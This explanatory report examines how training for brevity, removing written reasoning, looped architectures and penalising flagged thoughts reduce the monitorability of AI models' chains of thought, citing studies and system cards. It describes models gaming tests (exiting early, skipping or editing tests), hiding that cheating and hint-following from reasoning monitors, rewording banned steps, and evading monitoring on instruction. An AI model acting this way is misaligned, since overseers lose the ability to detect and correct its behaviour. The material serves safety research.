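Length penalties remove some kinds of text more than others. Hou and colleagues counted how often certain phrases appeared per 1,000 tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions. After training, phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction were much rarer, phrases that signal checking were slightly rarer, and phrases that accompany calculation were slightly more common.

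Arora and Zanette counted similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model. With the strongest penalty, its average number of backtracks per maths solution fell from 19.1 to 6.4, checks from 4.6 to 1.2, and attempts at another approach from 6.3 to 2.1.

The shortened reasoning is still easy to read. Hou and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. Perplexity barely changed, going from 1.91 to 1.90 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 2.37 to 2.24 for QwQ-32B. This suggests that the models had not started writing in a private shorthand. But low perplexity is not evidence of coverage or faithfulness, since a fluent justification that omits the real reason for an answer could score just as well.

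Much of the missing text was probably redundant for solving maths problems, but it may be more useful to a monitor. When a model wavers between two answers in writing, a reader can see what it considered and why it chose one. If the model writes only the argument for its final answer, the reader has less information about how it decided, even if that argument is complete.

The cuts are also largest on easy tasks. With α at 0.2, the 7-billion-parameter model used 83% fewer tokens on primary-school word problems but only 27% fewer on competition problems. That fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between reasoning that a model needs to write and reasoning that it tends to write without needing to. A length penalty that preserves correct answers should remove the unneeded reasoning first. The developer may see little change in accuracy, while a monitor loses most of the reasoning it reads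 on the tasks where the model could have hidden its reasons anyway.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Arora and Zanette also tested whether their models became less likely to mention what had influenced their answers. They gave the 7-billion-parameter models 5,000 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. They then counted how often a model that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

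The original model did so in 62.2% of cases. With a length penalty of strength α, the share fell to 58.3% at an α of 0.05, 48.0% at 0.1, 51.8% at 0.2 and 51.5% at 0.4. A comparable model that had never learned to reason at length did so in 30.1% of cases. Every penalised model was less open than the original, but a stronger penalty didn't always reduce openness further.

The scoring was crude, with a program searching the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". A model that noted the professor's view, promised to think independently, and then followed the hint anyway would still get credit. The results therefore show how often models mentioned the hint, not how often they admitted relying on it. A stricter criterion could well rank the models differently.

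Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, examined why training might favour responses that don't mention what influenced the answer. They used GPT-4o as a reward model, which scores responses during training. It preferred the unfaithful response to the faithful one 63% of the time for Gemini's reasoning model and 71% for Qwen's. They conclude that both reward models and length penalties can reinforce unfaithful responses.

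A length penalty favors responses that leave out a hint only if those responses tend to be shorter, which isn't always true. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. In their tests, shorter reasoning tended to be more faithful. A model can argue at length for a hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

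Lewis-Lim and colleagues give an example from Olmo3-7B before any training for brevity. The model had to say whether two patients had diabetes. Their descriptions differed only in genetic risk, which was low for the first patient and medium for the second. Olmo3-7B answered no for the first and yes for the second. In its long reasoning about the first patient, it discussed genetic risk, set it aside, and settled on blood glucose as the main factor. Three other models then predicted its answer for the second patient. All three were right when they saw only the first question and answer, but wrong when they also saw the reasoning.

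### Reasoning that predicts less

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the hard budget, the stated target and the group-relative penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on about 2,200 competition maths problems, and tested the stated-target models at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. That gave them 15 settings to compare with the original models.

The faithfulness tests covered seven unrelated tasks, such as predicting whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave. They used normalised simulatability gain, which measures how much the reasoning helps another model predict the answers to similar questions. The gain was significantly lower than the original model's in 11 of the 15 settings. The table shows the gain for two of the models, along with their results on a standard maths test.

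| Model and training | Average reasoning tokens (maths) | Accuracy (maths) | Faithfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 4,406 | 92% | 0.30 |
| Hard budget | 1,781 | 91% | 0.30 |
| Group-relative penalty | 855 | 91% | 0.33 |
| Stated target, 512 | 347 | 68% | 0.31 |
| Stated target, 1,000 | 429 | 70% | 0.26 |
| Stated target, 3,000 | 2,687 | 87% | 0.25 |
| Olmo3-7B, original | 5,050 | 92% | 0.38 |
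| Hard budget | 3,410 | 93% | 0.39 |
| Group-relative penalty | 1,467 | 90% | 0.30 |
| Stated target, 512 | 1,231 | 68% | 0.22 |
| Stated target, 1,000 | 1,292 | 71% | 0.21 |
| Stated target, 3,000 | 1,422 | 67% | 0.20 |

Length explains little of this. Olmo3-7B wrote about as much after training with the group-relative penalty as it did with a stated target of 3,000 tokens, but the penalty gave 90% accuracy and a faithfulness gain of 0.30, while the target gave 67% and 0.20. The model had hardly learned to follow stated targets, since it wrote between 1,231 and 1,422 tokens whichever target it got. Aggarwal and Welleck got much better results with their stated-target method, using about 40,000 training problems, so the low scores here may reflect this particular training as much as the method.

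Most of the lost faithfulness came from the trained models more often giving different answers to the same question. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in answer consistency but only at 0.46 with the change in length.

The diabetes task is an extreme case. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a stated target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes for 91% of patients in the diabetic range, about half of those in the prediabetic range and a quarter of those with normal glucose, but it still presented glucose as the main risk factor. Its faithfulness gain fell from 0.77 to 0.12, although its explanations would have looked much the same to a reader.

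That is a loss for anyone who reads the reasoning to learn how the model will treat the next patient. But the model hasn't hidden anything, and a fuller explanation would not have made its answers more predictable. Training also made some models more consistent. On a bank-marketing task, Qwen3-4B's gain rose by about 0.20 with stated targets.

A smaller part of the loss did come from the text. Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked separately at cases where changing the question had changed the model's answer. Even the original models' reasoning made predictions two to three percentage points worse in these cases. After the models were trained for brevity, their reasoning made predictions worse by a further three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings.

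### When a monitor misses the influence

Monitorability declined less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it with g-mean², the product of the monitor's true positive and true negative rates, in two situations. In one, the model advised a user whose preferences it could learn from a profile or from material such as emails and browsing history, and the monitor had to tell whether the model had adapted its answer to please the user. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest reasoning still tended to begin with a summary of the user's profile and to relate the answer to the user's views.

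The other situation used medical questions with a misleading cue, either that most colleagues favour a certain wrong answer or that doctors most often diagnose it. The score fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but training with the stated target of 512 tokens lowered it by more than 0.2 for all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

Training hid the cue's influence in two ways. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40%, compared with 6% for the original model. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue only as confirmation, making a clinical argument for the wrong answer and then remarking that colleagues agreed. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A monitor that only searched for a mention of colleagues would count these responses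 as open about the cue, even though they don't present it as the reason for the answer.

How much training had compressed a model's reasoning mattered more than how long the reasoning was. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B with a hard budget, but its monitorability was 0.49, while Qwen3-8B's was 0.83. Monitorability losses correlated with compression relative to the original model at 0.68. A developer therefore can't choose a safe minimum length from another model's results and has to compare each model with its own earlier version.

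Two other studies, both of which Lewis-Lim and colleagues discuss, reached different conclusions. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Pressure*, found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but their models learned to game the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This presumably worked because a program that counts words by looking for spaces would find very few in Chinese. The switch makes the reasoning less legible to an English-speaking reader, though it doesn't necessarily reduce coverage.

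*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on simple artificial tasks. The penalty applied only to reasoning above a fixed length. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) also counts compression among the kinds of training that can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its behaviour, though further training recovered most or all of the loss.

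### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in training. In the experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, hard budgets damaged faithfulness least, leaving it intact in two of the three models, perhaps because they put no pressure on responses that already fit. Stated targets damaged it most, and the 512-token target also produced the only large losses of monitorability. A fixed target is the same for easy and hard problems, so on hard ones the model may have to drop steps it needs, which would also explain the lower accuracy.

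Whether shorter reasoning still mentions an influence also depends on the type of influence. When a model advises a user, the user's preferences are part of the task, and the model can mention them in one sentence. In a medical question, colleagues' opinions compete with the clinical evidence for space, and a model under pressure to be brief can omit them and still present a case that looks complete. A hidden plan would probably be more like the colleagues' opinions than the user's preferences, because the task gives the model no reason to mention it.

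The measures can also give different results for the same text. G-mean² gives full credit for flagging a large enough share of the cued answers. If the required share were two thirds, a fall from 80% to 67% wouldn't lower the score, but it would lower Arora and Zanette's count of mentions. Their models could therefore have started mentioning hints less often without scoring worse on monitorability.

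None of these experiments tested a model that was pursuing a harmful goal. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which a model has to carry out a hidden task alongside its assigned one, but found that even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough. The models that researchers outside the large companies can afford to train are too weak for the test that matters most. OpenAI's two training runs did not isolate the effect of a length penalty.

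### How much better would the model have to behave?

A developer might accept some loss of visibility if a model that reasons briefly also misbehaved less. The formula for undetected harm shows how much less. If the damage from each attempt stays the same, harm stays level when

fall in attempts = 1 − old miss rate / new miss rate

If we count a hint that the model followed but did not mention as a miss, Arora and Zanette's figures can stand in for the miss rates. The original model did not mention 37.8% of the hints it followed, and the model trained with an α of 0.1 did not mention 52.0%. The break-even fall in attempts is therefore 1 − 37.8/52.0, or about 27%. If the original model made 1,000 attempts, 378 would go unnoticed, and the trained model could make no more than 727 without exceeding that number. With an α of 0.05, the miss rate rose only to 41.7%, so a fall of about 9% would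 be enough.

The calculation is only an illustration, because following a professor's hint isn't harmful in itself, a search for two words is a poor monitor, and a real developer would also monitor the model's actions. But whatever the figures, the same percentage-point increase in the miss rate matters more when the monitor was better to begin with. An increase from 5% to 10% halves the average number of attempts before the monitor misses one, whereas an increase from 50% to 55% reduces it by only 9%.

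Training for brevity shows little sign of bringing such an improvement. In the experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, it left most models about as inclined to please the user as before, and it made several of them easier to mislead with the medical cues. For example, a remark that doctors most often diagnose a certain condition made the original Olmo3-7B 25 percentage points more likely to give that wrong answer. After training with the group-relative penalty, the same remark made the model 39 points more likely to do so.

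## If the written reasoning is removed, does the reasoning stop?

A developer can go further than training for brevity and make a model answer with no written reasoning. The model can still solve any problem it could already solve in a single forward pass. Only problems that need more sequential steps than one pass allows become harder or impossible. Removing written reasoning therefore limits how difficult a task the model can manage, and that limit rose quickly in 2026.

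### Several steps in one pass

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands. Earlier layers can connect Mount Fuji to Japan, and later layers can connect Japan to Tokyo, so the model can answer "Tokyo" without writing "Japan". But if the network can look up capitals only in layers before the one that identifies the country, the lookup fails, because information can't return to an earlier layer within a pass. A model can therefore have both facts stored and still get the combined question wrong until it writes the country's name.

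Longer problems fit into one pass if the network can do most of the work in parallel. For example, a network can sum 1,024 numbers by adding them in 512 pairs, then adding the 512 results in 256 pairs, and so on. This takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds. If each round takes two layers, a network with 60 layers needs only 20 of them.

Another calculation starts with 3 and repeatedly squares the latest result, divides by 1,007 and keeps the remainder. The first results are 9, 81, 519, 492 and 384. Reaching the 1,000th result takes about as many operations as the addition did, but each step needs the result of the previous one. If each step takes four layers, the same network can compute only 15 results in one pass. With a divisor as small as 1,007, the results soon start to repeat, which allows a shortcut. For a divisor hundreds of digits long with secret factors, nobody knows a general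 shortcut on an ordinary computer.

If the model is allowed to write, it can write down the 15th result, continue from there in later passes, and reach the 1,000th after writing 66 intermediate results. A network that could do 30 steps per pass would have to write only 33. The layer counts are invented, but they show that a network that reasons better internally writes down fewer steps long before it can do without writing.

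### Putting a human time on it

No-CoT capability is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning. To measure it, testers make the model answer immediately and count how often it is right. They have to check that it does answer immediately, since some models don't. Qwen3-8B, for example, kept writing at length with its thinking switched off.

A percentage on one test is hard to interpret, and it stops rising once models solve every problem. Researchers therefore also express no-CoT capability as a time horizon. They record or estimate how long a skilled person needs for each problem, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve such as this one:

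chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to solve a problem, k sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 8 minutes and k equal to 1, the model would solve 75% of the problems that take a person 2 minutes and 40 seconds, and 25% of those that take 24 minutes.

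The horizon measures how difficult problems are for people, while the model itself answers in moments. A person might need half an hour to do a page of arithmetic that a network can do in parallel, or to find a formula that the model remembers. A long horizon therefore doesn't prove that the model performs a long chain of hidden steps. A horizon measured on maths problems is also weak evidence of how well a model could plan a deception without writing out its reasoning.

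### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

OpenAI treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. So far it has relied on the chain of thought (CoT) for much of that monitorability. In its lifecycle study of November 2026, OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability. The first, no-CoT capability, shows how much a model could leave out of its text. The second, CoT controllability, is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request, which shows how far it could alter what remains.

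The link with pretraining runs through perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half would lower the perplexity to 2. OpenAI found that base models (models with only pretraining) with lower perplexity lead to models that reason better without writing out their reasoning.

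Pretraining is a plausible explanation for this. During pretraining, a model has to predict each token in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Human text often gives results without their derivation, such as the total on a bill or the next move in a chess game. To predict those tokens well, the network has to do the missing steps internally. Pretraining would then directly reward unwritten reasoning, whether or not the developer intended it.

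*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026), presents further evidence that base models' perplexity is strongly correlated with their no-CoT time horizons. Draganover asks every leading company to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across successive models can't isolate the cause, because newer models also differ in size, training data and architecture. But it lets a developer estimate how much a model will be able to do without written reasoning before the model has learned to write its reasoning out.

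OpenAI's perplexity record suggests that the change is recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's scores hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Its models improved in that period mostly through post-training, including training to reason in writing. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If the link between perplexity and no-CoT capability holds, much of the progress up to late 2025 came with more written reasoning for monitors to read, but much of the progress since then has been in reasoning that isn't written down.

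The record is limited because perplexity measures only pretraining. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides it into tokens. OpenAI concedes that it had little test text that its models had not seen in training.

Architecture can raise no-CoT capability too. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can each increase the other proxy, CoT controllability. Model-generated data is text from earlier models that developers use to train new ones. It may include reasoning that follows instructions about its own form, which a new model could imitate. The reinforcement learning result reverses an earlier finding. In March 2026, when OpenAI introduced the CoT-Control benchmark to measure controllability, it found low scores that fell further as training went on, and judged its models' reasoning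 generally easy to monitor.

OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model may write out its reasoning from habit even when it could solve the problem silently, and one that can reshape its reasoning on request may never do so unasked. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) leaves open whether higher controllability lowers monitorability in practice, but cites one experiment in which controllability predicted which models would disguise their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. OpenAI still concludes from the two proxies together that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

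### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached a similar view from outside the companies. In May 2026 it published a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how the ability to oversee AI might erode. It introduced the work under the title *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* and has since tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in its tests of unreleased models. By December, Taylor and colleagues had reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

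AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when someone asks them to. It adds that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

The largest change in a single model came in September, with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety testing report published at launch, includes results from AISI's pre-release tests. AISI estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon on maths problems at about 30 minutes, far above that of any earlier GPT model. The comparison did not include Claude or Gemini models, so it can't show whether Astra is unusual among leading models.

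AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training and remembered the answers instead of reasoning. The institute also had little time for the test and could not complete its evaluations of Astra's monitorability as an agent. OpenAI's perplexity results support the same trend, but the size of the jump depends on this one estimate.

### Thinking longer without writing

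The gains so far have come from better use of a fixed number of layers. A developer can also lengthen each pass with a looped transformer, a design known as recurrent depth.

The imaginary 60-layer model from the first section had an opaque serial depth of about 5,160 operations, or 86 per layer. If it ran its middle 20 layers three times, information would pass through 20 + 60 + 20 = 100 layers on the way to each token, and the depth would rise to about 8,600. The model would have no more parameters than before, so it would take up less memory than a network with 100 separate layers. In the squaring example, at four layers a step, it could do 25 steps in a pass, up from 15.

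A looped model still has to produce a token at the end of each pass. If the number of loops is fixed, its unwritten reasoning can be longer than an unlooped model's, but is still limited. If the model can choose how many times to loop, the limit depends on the maximum the developer allows.

Latent reasoning removes that limit, because the model can carry its internal state from one step to the next many times before it writes anything. A monitor would not see these steps in readable form. A thousand of them would give the imaginary model an opaque depth of about 5.2 million operations. Each step can also pass on much more information than a token, because an internal state of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 131,072 bits, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18.

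In the recorded talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years ago people expected agents to reason in vectors, leaving overseers with only their behaviour to judge. Transformers that reason in text were a lucky exception, because overseers can read their reasoning. Latent reasoning would remove that advantage by design, while a few loops would only weaken it. A developer can also train a model to do internally the steps it used to write, without changing its architecture.

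### What is known about Astra's design

The Information first reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Fortune wrote that the method applied to part of the architecture and could make a model considerably cheaper to run. Safety experts told the magazine that because of it, people might sooner lose the ability to follow an agent's reasoning. Raschka still treated the architecture as a rumour when he explained looped transformers, and he questioned whether looping had anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

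OpenAI's own statements are narrower. In the system card's section on data and training, the company describes how Astra learned to reason through reinforcement learning but not how its network is built. Pachocki's figure for depth, within a factor of two of GPT-4's, would allow loops on the scale of the example above. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to its greater intelligence and not to changes in architecture.

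Korbak's explanation fits the lifecycle study's finding on perplexity. But the same study found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without writing it out, so looping could have contributed at least a little. To separate the two, someone would have to compare Astra with a similar model trained without loops. Training data is another possible explanation, since recent internet text contains many discussions of how AI companies read their models' reasoning.

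### Less to read in Astra's reasoning

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. For the system card, it compared three monitors: one that saw only the reasoning, one that saw only the actions and outputs, and one that saw everything. It measured recall, the share of bad cases that each monitor caught.

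The monitor that read only the reasoning caught less of Astra's misbehaviour than that of earlier models, largely because Astra wrote less. The drop was mostly in tests of destructive actions, questions about health, and SHADE-Arena, the benchmark of hidden side tasks. On some other tests, Astra was almost as easy to monitor as Sol. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra. That helps catch misconduct visible in a model's actions, but it helps less when a model deliberately performs below its ability, because its actions may look like honest failure.

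Astra also had much higher CoT controllability than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about the form of that reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI and AISI told recent models to evade monitoring, the models succeeded more often than earlier ones had.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needs inside text about something else. When researchers gave it an unrelated maths problem to solve alongside its main task, a monitor with access to everything, set to look for such problems, always detected the extra reasoning. The company infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that take little reasoning. The test is the best evidence that Korbak and colleagues' distinction between necessary and habitual reasoning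 still holds for a current model.

However, it offers less protection than it might seem to, because even when a harmful project needs a lot of written work, only a small part of that work may be incriminating. A model could write out file names, dates and calculations that would look ordinary in any project, and leave the purpose unwritten. The maths problem was easy to spot because every step was out of place.

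OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on both how many bad actions occur and what share of them monitors catch. If that share had fallen from 90% to 45%, the number of flags would have halved with no improvement in behaviour. A fall that large is unlikely for a monitor that also sees actions, and other tests support the claim that Astra is better aligned. Still, some of the drop in flags could be due to Astra no longer writing down reasoning that monitors would have flagged.

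The company has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit, but Gizmodo noted that it did not explain how it would define that limit. The company warned in the system card that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company was progressively less able to rely on monitoring the chain of thought.

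### What switching off reasoning still prevents

The table uses the time-horizon curve, with k equal to 1, to give a rough idea of what a model loses when it can't write. It shows the chance that a model completes a task without written reasoning. The 1-minute and 8-minute horizons are made up for comparison, and the 30-minute horizon is AISI's estimate for Astra on maths.

| Time a person needs | Horizon of 1 minute | Horizon of 8 minutes | Horizon of 30 minutes |
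|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17% | 62% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 12% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 3% | 11% |

With written reasoning switched off, the weakest model can do almost nothing beyond simple recall and short calculations. The middle model can do most five-minute tasks, such as inventing a plausible excuse or spotting a flaw in a short program, but would seldom complete an hour-long one. The strongest, with a horizon of 30 minutes, mostly cannot do long tasks but can do shorter ones. The same restriction protects less as models improve because they need to write less, and the shortest harmful tasks are the first it fails to prevent.

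An agent can also get around the limit by working in steps small enough that each needs only one pass, such as saving a result to a file, or running a command and continuing from its output. GPT-5.6-luna did something like this when it made about four times as many calls with its reasoning turned off. This makes long projects possible again, but a monitor that watches actions can see the files and commands.

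Removing written reasoning can do more harm than good if it makes monitors miss more harmful tasks. Suppose that a model with written reasoning would complete 80% of the harmful one-hour tasks it attempted, and that monitors would miss 10% of those, so 8% of attempts would cause undetected harm. Suppose also that monitors would miss 40% of completed tasks without the reasoning. Switching reasoning off would then cut undetected harm to about 0.7% of attempts for the model with a one-minute horizon and about 5% for the eight-minute model, but raise it to 13% for the 30-minute model. Under these assumptions, the break-even horizon is 15 minutes. Models with longer horizons can do so much without writing that overseers would be better off letting them write.

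## What happens when a model is penalised for particular thoughts?

A developer can let a model reason at length but lower its reward whenever a forbidden thought appears in the text. If a model writes "Let's hack" before it cheats, this penalty might stop the cheating, but it might also teach the model to cheat without writing about it, because the penalty depends on what the model writes.

### Putting the monitor into the reward

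To penalise thoughts during reinforcement learning, the developer keeps the program that checks each result and adds a monitor that reads the reasoning behind it:

reward = 1 if the result passes the tests and the monitor raises no flag, otherwise 0

An honest solution that works gets a reward of 1, and so does a cheating attempt with nothing suspicious in its reasoning. A cheating attempt that the model announces gets 0.

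Suppose cheating always passes the tests, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and the monitor misses 5% of cheating attempts. The average reward is then 0.05 for cheating and 0.40 for honesty, so training favours honest attempts. But cheating is rewarded only when the monitor misses it, so training also favours cheating that evades the monitor over open cheating. If the miss rate rises above 40%, cheating has a higher average reward than honesty. On a task so hard that honest attempts pass only 2% of the time, cheating has the higher average reward even at a 5% miss rate.

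### OpenAI's experiment

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) first tried a monitor that did not affect the reward. OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model at the time on programming tasks, which required it to edit code until a set of tests passed. The model found two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the software skip tests.

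Both tricks left a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could search for it afterwards and find any cheating the monitor had missed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it monitored. The table shows the share of cheating attempts it caught.

| What the monitor saw | Ending the program early | Skipping tests | Both tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
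| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The text search confirmed 81% of the flags made without the reasoning and 77% of those made with it. Some of the unconfirmed flags may have been for other kinds of cheating.

For the penalty experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced model and made cheating easy. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once the researchers restored the originals. They could therefore count cheating without using the model's reasoning, which was all the monitor saw.

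Without a penalty, the model cheated more as training went on, but its reasoning showed this openly, and by halfway through the monitor caught almost every case. With the penalty, the model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it because the reasoning now read like an ordinary attempt to fix the code. Anwar and colleagues later trained a small model against a monitor and selected a version that cheated on 86.3% of tasks. The monitor caught 1.4% of those cases, though further training partly repaired the problem.

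A monitor that also saw the model's actions could have detected the edited tests, but Baker and colleagues left the actions out to isolate what happened to the reasoning. The cheating was also simple enough to need little planning, and a more complicated scheme might be hard to carry out without writing it down. Baker and colleagues expected this to get easier as models improved. Models have since become more capable without a chain of thought, which supports that expectation.

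### Why a light penalty looks safe

Baker and colleagues also tested the monitor as a filter. A model wrote up to 32 solutions to a task, and they kept the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model got more honest solutions through the filter than the unpenalised one, and no more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through, the rate at which its cheating solutions got through began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised model's stayed low.

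By the middle of training, the unpenalised model often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries, because it cheated so frequently and its reasoning showed it. The penalised model always produced at least one. A developer who could see only the monitor's verdicts would have preferred the penalised model.

If developers could tell when a model starts to hide its intentions, they could stop penalising its thoughts just before then and keep the early gain. The researchers could tell because they had planted the opportunity to cheat and knew how to check for cheating. Most real tasks have no such check, so the developer sees only that the number of flags falls, which happens whether the model stops cheating or just stops mentioning it.

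If a penalty makes the reasoning useless to a monitor, overseers can judge only the model's actions. For the two programming tricks, that would raise the miss rate from 5% to 40%. By the break-even formula for undetected harm, cheating would then have to fall by 1 − 5/40, or 87.5%, to keep undetected cheating from rising. This figure is only a rough guide, because the miss rates come from a different model from the penalised one. But the penalised model still cheated at what Baker and colleagues call a fairly high rate.

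### Banning words

In *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, McCarthy, Skaf and colleagues (2025) penalised models for using certain strings of text in reasoning that they needed for the task. The models substituted other strings and continued to solve the task by the same method.

When the banned strings belonged to a wider class, the model also learned to replace other members of that class, including some that never appeared in training. A developer who bans a few terms therefore can't assume that the rest of the model's vocabulary will keep its usual meaning.

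McCarthy and colleagues point out that a forbidden thought can disappear from view because the model now does that step internally or because it expresses the step in other words. A better monitor might recover a reworded step, since the information is still in the text, but it can't recover one that was never written down. The models in their study reworded the steps, which leaves coverage intact but reduces legibility.

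### When only the output is graded

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that penalising bad outputs instead of thoughts can still hide bad behaviour from a monitor, even when the grader never sees the reasoning.

Training pressure on a model's answers also affects its reasoning, partly through generalisation. The same network writes both, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe as well.

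The other is that each token depends on the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives a safe-looking answer 90% of the time after bland reasoning and 60% of the time after reasoning that mentions a harmful option. Even if only the answer is graded, bland reasoning leads to higher reward on average, so training makes it more common.

The paper introduces a mitigation for each problem. The first problem arises because the reasoning and the answer share a network, and the second because the reasoning gets credit for the answer's score, so the mitigations have to weaken these links. Compared with ordinary training, they improved monitorability, task performance or both, without reducing either. The paper concludes that preserving monitorability is harder than people had thought.

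A badly designed reward can cause trouble even if nobody is trying to make the model look safe. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that contradicted their instructions:

- The instructions set a word limit, but the model earned a reward only for exceeding it.
- The model had to compare two answers that people liked equally, but it earned more for preferring the one from Google's Gemini.
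- The model had to write a correct program, but it earned a reward only if the program passed some tests and failed others.

By the end of training, the models did what the reward favoured in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for copies trained on the correct reward. The monitor flagged only 18% of these cases. Its average g-mean² for detecting them was 0.13, below the 0.25 that random flagging would score. On the first task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit.

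OpenAI's unpenalised model also earned rewards for cheating, but it wrote down its intentions. The difference is probably that it had to find the tests and decide how to change them, whereas a model needs no plan to write too much or to favour one company's answers. The programming results fit this explanation less well, because monitorability differed greatly between training runs of the same model and was close to zero for one of the three models.

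Baker and colleagues also list weaker pressures on a model's reasoning. When developers use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks, they fix the flaws that models exploit openly, but models continue to earn rewards for exploiting others without comment. And if users choose between answers after seeing a summary of the reasoning, their choices can gradually reshape that reasoning. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence that fixing flaws this way was pushing models towards cheating that the monitor couldn't find, and they called for more research on these weaker pressures.

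### Can models control what they write?

A model that can't change its reasoning even when asked to should have difficulty hiding a plan. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance. The company's CoT-Control benchmark contains more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a problem from an established test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to reason entirely in lowercase or to avoid certain words connected with the problem. Controllability is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

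The 13 models tested followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They had usually understood what to do, since they often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would make the models comply more often, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

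Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning than smaller ones, though the advantage tapered off with size. More thinking time and further training both reduced control. A small Olmo model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths. At the time, the methods that improved models' reasoning also seemed to make that reasoning harder to manipulate.

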